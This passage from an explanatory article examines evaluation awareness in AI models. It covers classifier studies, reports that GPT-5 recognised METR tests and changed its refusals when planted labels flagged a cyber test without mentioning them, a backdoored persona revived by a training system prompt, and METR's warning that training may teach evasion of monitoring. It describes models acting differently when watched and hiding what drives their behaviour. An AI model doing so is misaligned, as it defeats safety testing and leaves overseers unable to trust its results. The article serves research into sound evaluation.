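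For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest. But the questions prompted the models to consider whether the transcript came from a test, which they might not do otherwise. The researchers therefore treat the scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

Researchers can measure a model's internal activity without asking it such a question. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts by the internal activity of each of the six models studied. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour in response.

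METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, observed substantial situational awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the model reason about its test environment.

"Test" is also a label that the model has to reach from clues. A great deal of text connects exam questions and contrived dilemmas with testing, probably in both orders, but much less connects a particular prompt with the name of a particular benchmark. One-way links are therefore more likely to prevent a model from naming the benchmark than from recognising that it is being tested.

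The name could still make a difference. A model that only suspects it is being tested can be careful in general, while one that recalls the Burrow test may also remember how Latent scores it.

There is some evidence that models can identify who is testing them. In a short LessWrong post, Ivanov reports that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised that it was in an evaluation by METR or Redwood Research. Both organisations have published a good deal about their work, so the model could have learned the relevant links from pretraining. Ivanov doesn't say which clues the model used.

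The prompt can also reveal a test's purpose. According to METR's account, quoted by Ivanov, the testers planted fake labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. A file name or a copied web address could reveal the test's name in the same way, so the model would not need a link from description to name.

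The third claim is probably right for little-known tests, since a paper about a benchmark usually gives the name in its title, before any description. A forum thread may reverse the order when one person asks which benchmark contains a certain puzzle and another replies with the name. Such text becomes more likely as more people discuss a test.

The fourth claim is most plausible when the developer deploys the model without tools or room to reason in writing. Many current assistants can list tests they know and check each one, or search the web for a distinctive sentence from the prompt.

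### Whether a safety assessment should count the limit

The argument is strongest when a model without tools must recall the name of an obscure test from its questions alone. It doesn't hold for recognising tests in general, or when the prompt contains the name. An assessor could reasonably think a model is less likely to use the published scoring rules of an obscure test, but shouldn't conclude that the model will behave the same in tests as in real use.

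Even in the narrow case, it would be risky to rely on a limit that nobody designed. A developer might add reversed examples to improve ordinary recall and give the model the missing links without considering the effect on tests. New web pages could also supply those links in the next training run. A business could connect an existing model to a search engine, which would remove the need for the links without further training.

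The limit is also hard to verify. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent their model from taking on Hitler's identity by adding a system prompt during training that asked it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in no more than 1% of replies. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with some other prompts, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. An assessor who tested the models only without a system prompt could have wrongly concluded that they could no longer make the connection.

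Removing the limit can improve safety. Shen and colleagues trained models to state their triggers so that developers could find and remove backdoors. A developer that kept one-way links to make tests harder to recognise might also make it harder for the model to report what changes its behaviour.

Developers have more dependable options, such as keeping documents about a test out of the training data and removing identifying labels from the prompts. They can also show the finished model sample questions and ask it to name the test, with the same tools and reasoning it will have once deployed. If it repeatedly fails, that is evidence that this particular model doesn't recognize the test, whatever the cause. They would need to repeat the check after further training or a change of tools.

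These measures still wouldn't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test of some kind. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside each benchmark's results, how well models detect that benchmark. They also recommend that any safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) consider that the model may behave differently in deployment.

METR also warns that repeated training might only teach a model to evade monitoring more successfully. It says conventional testing before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
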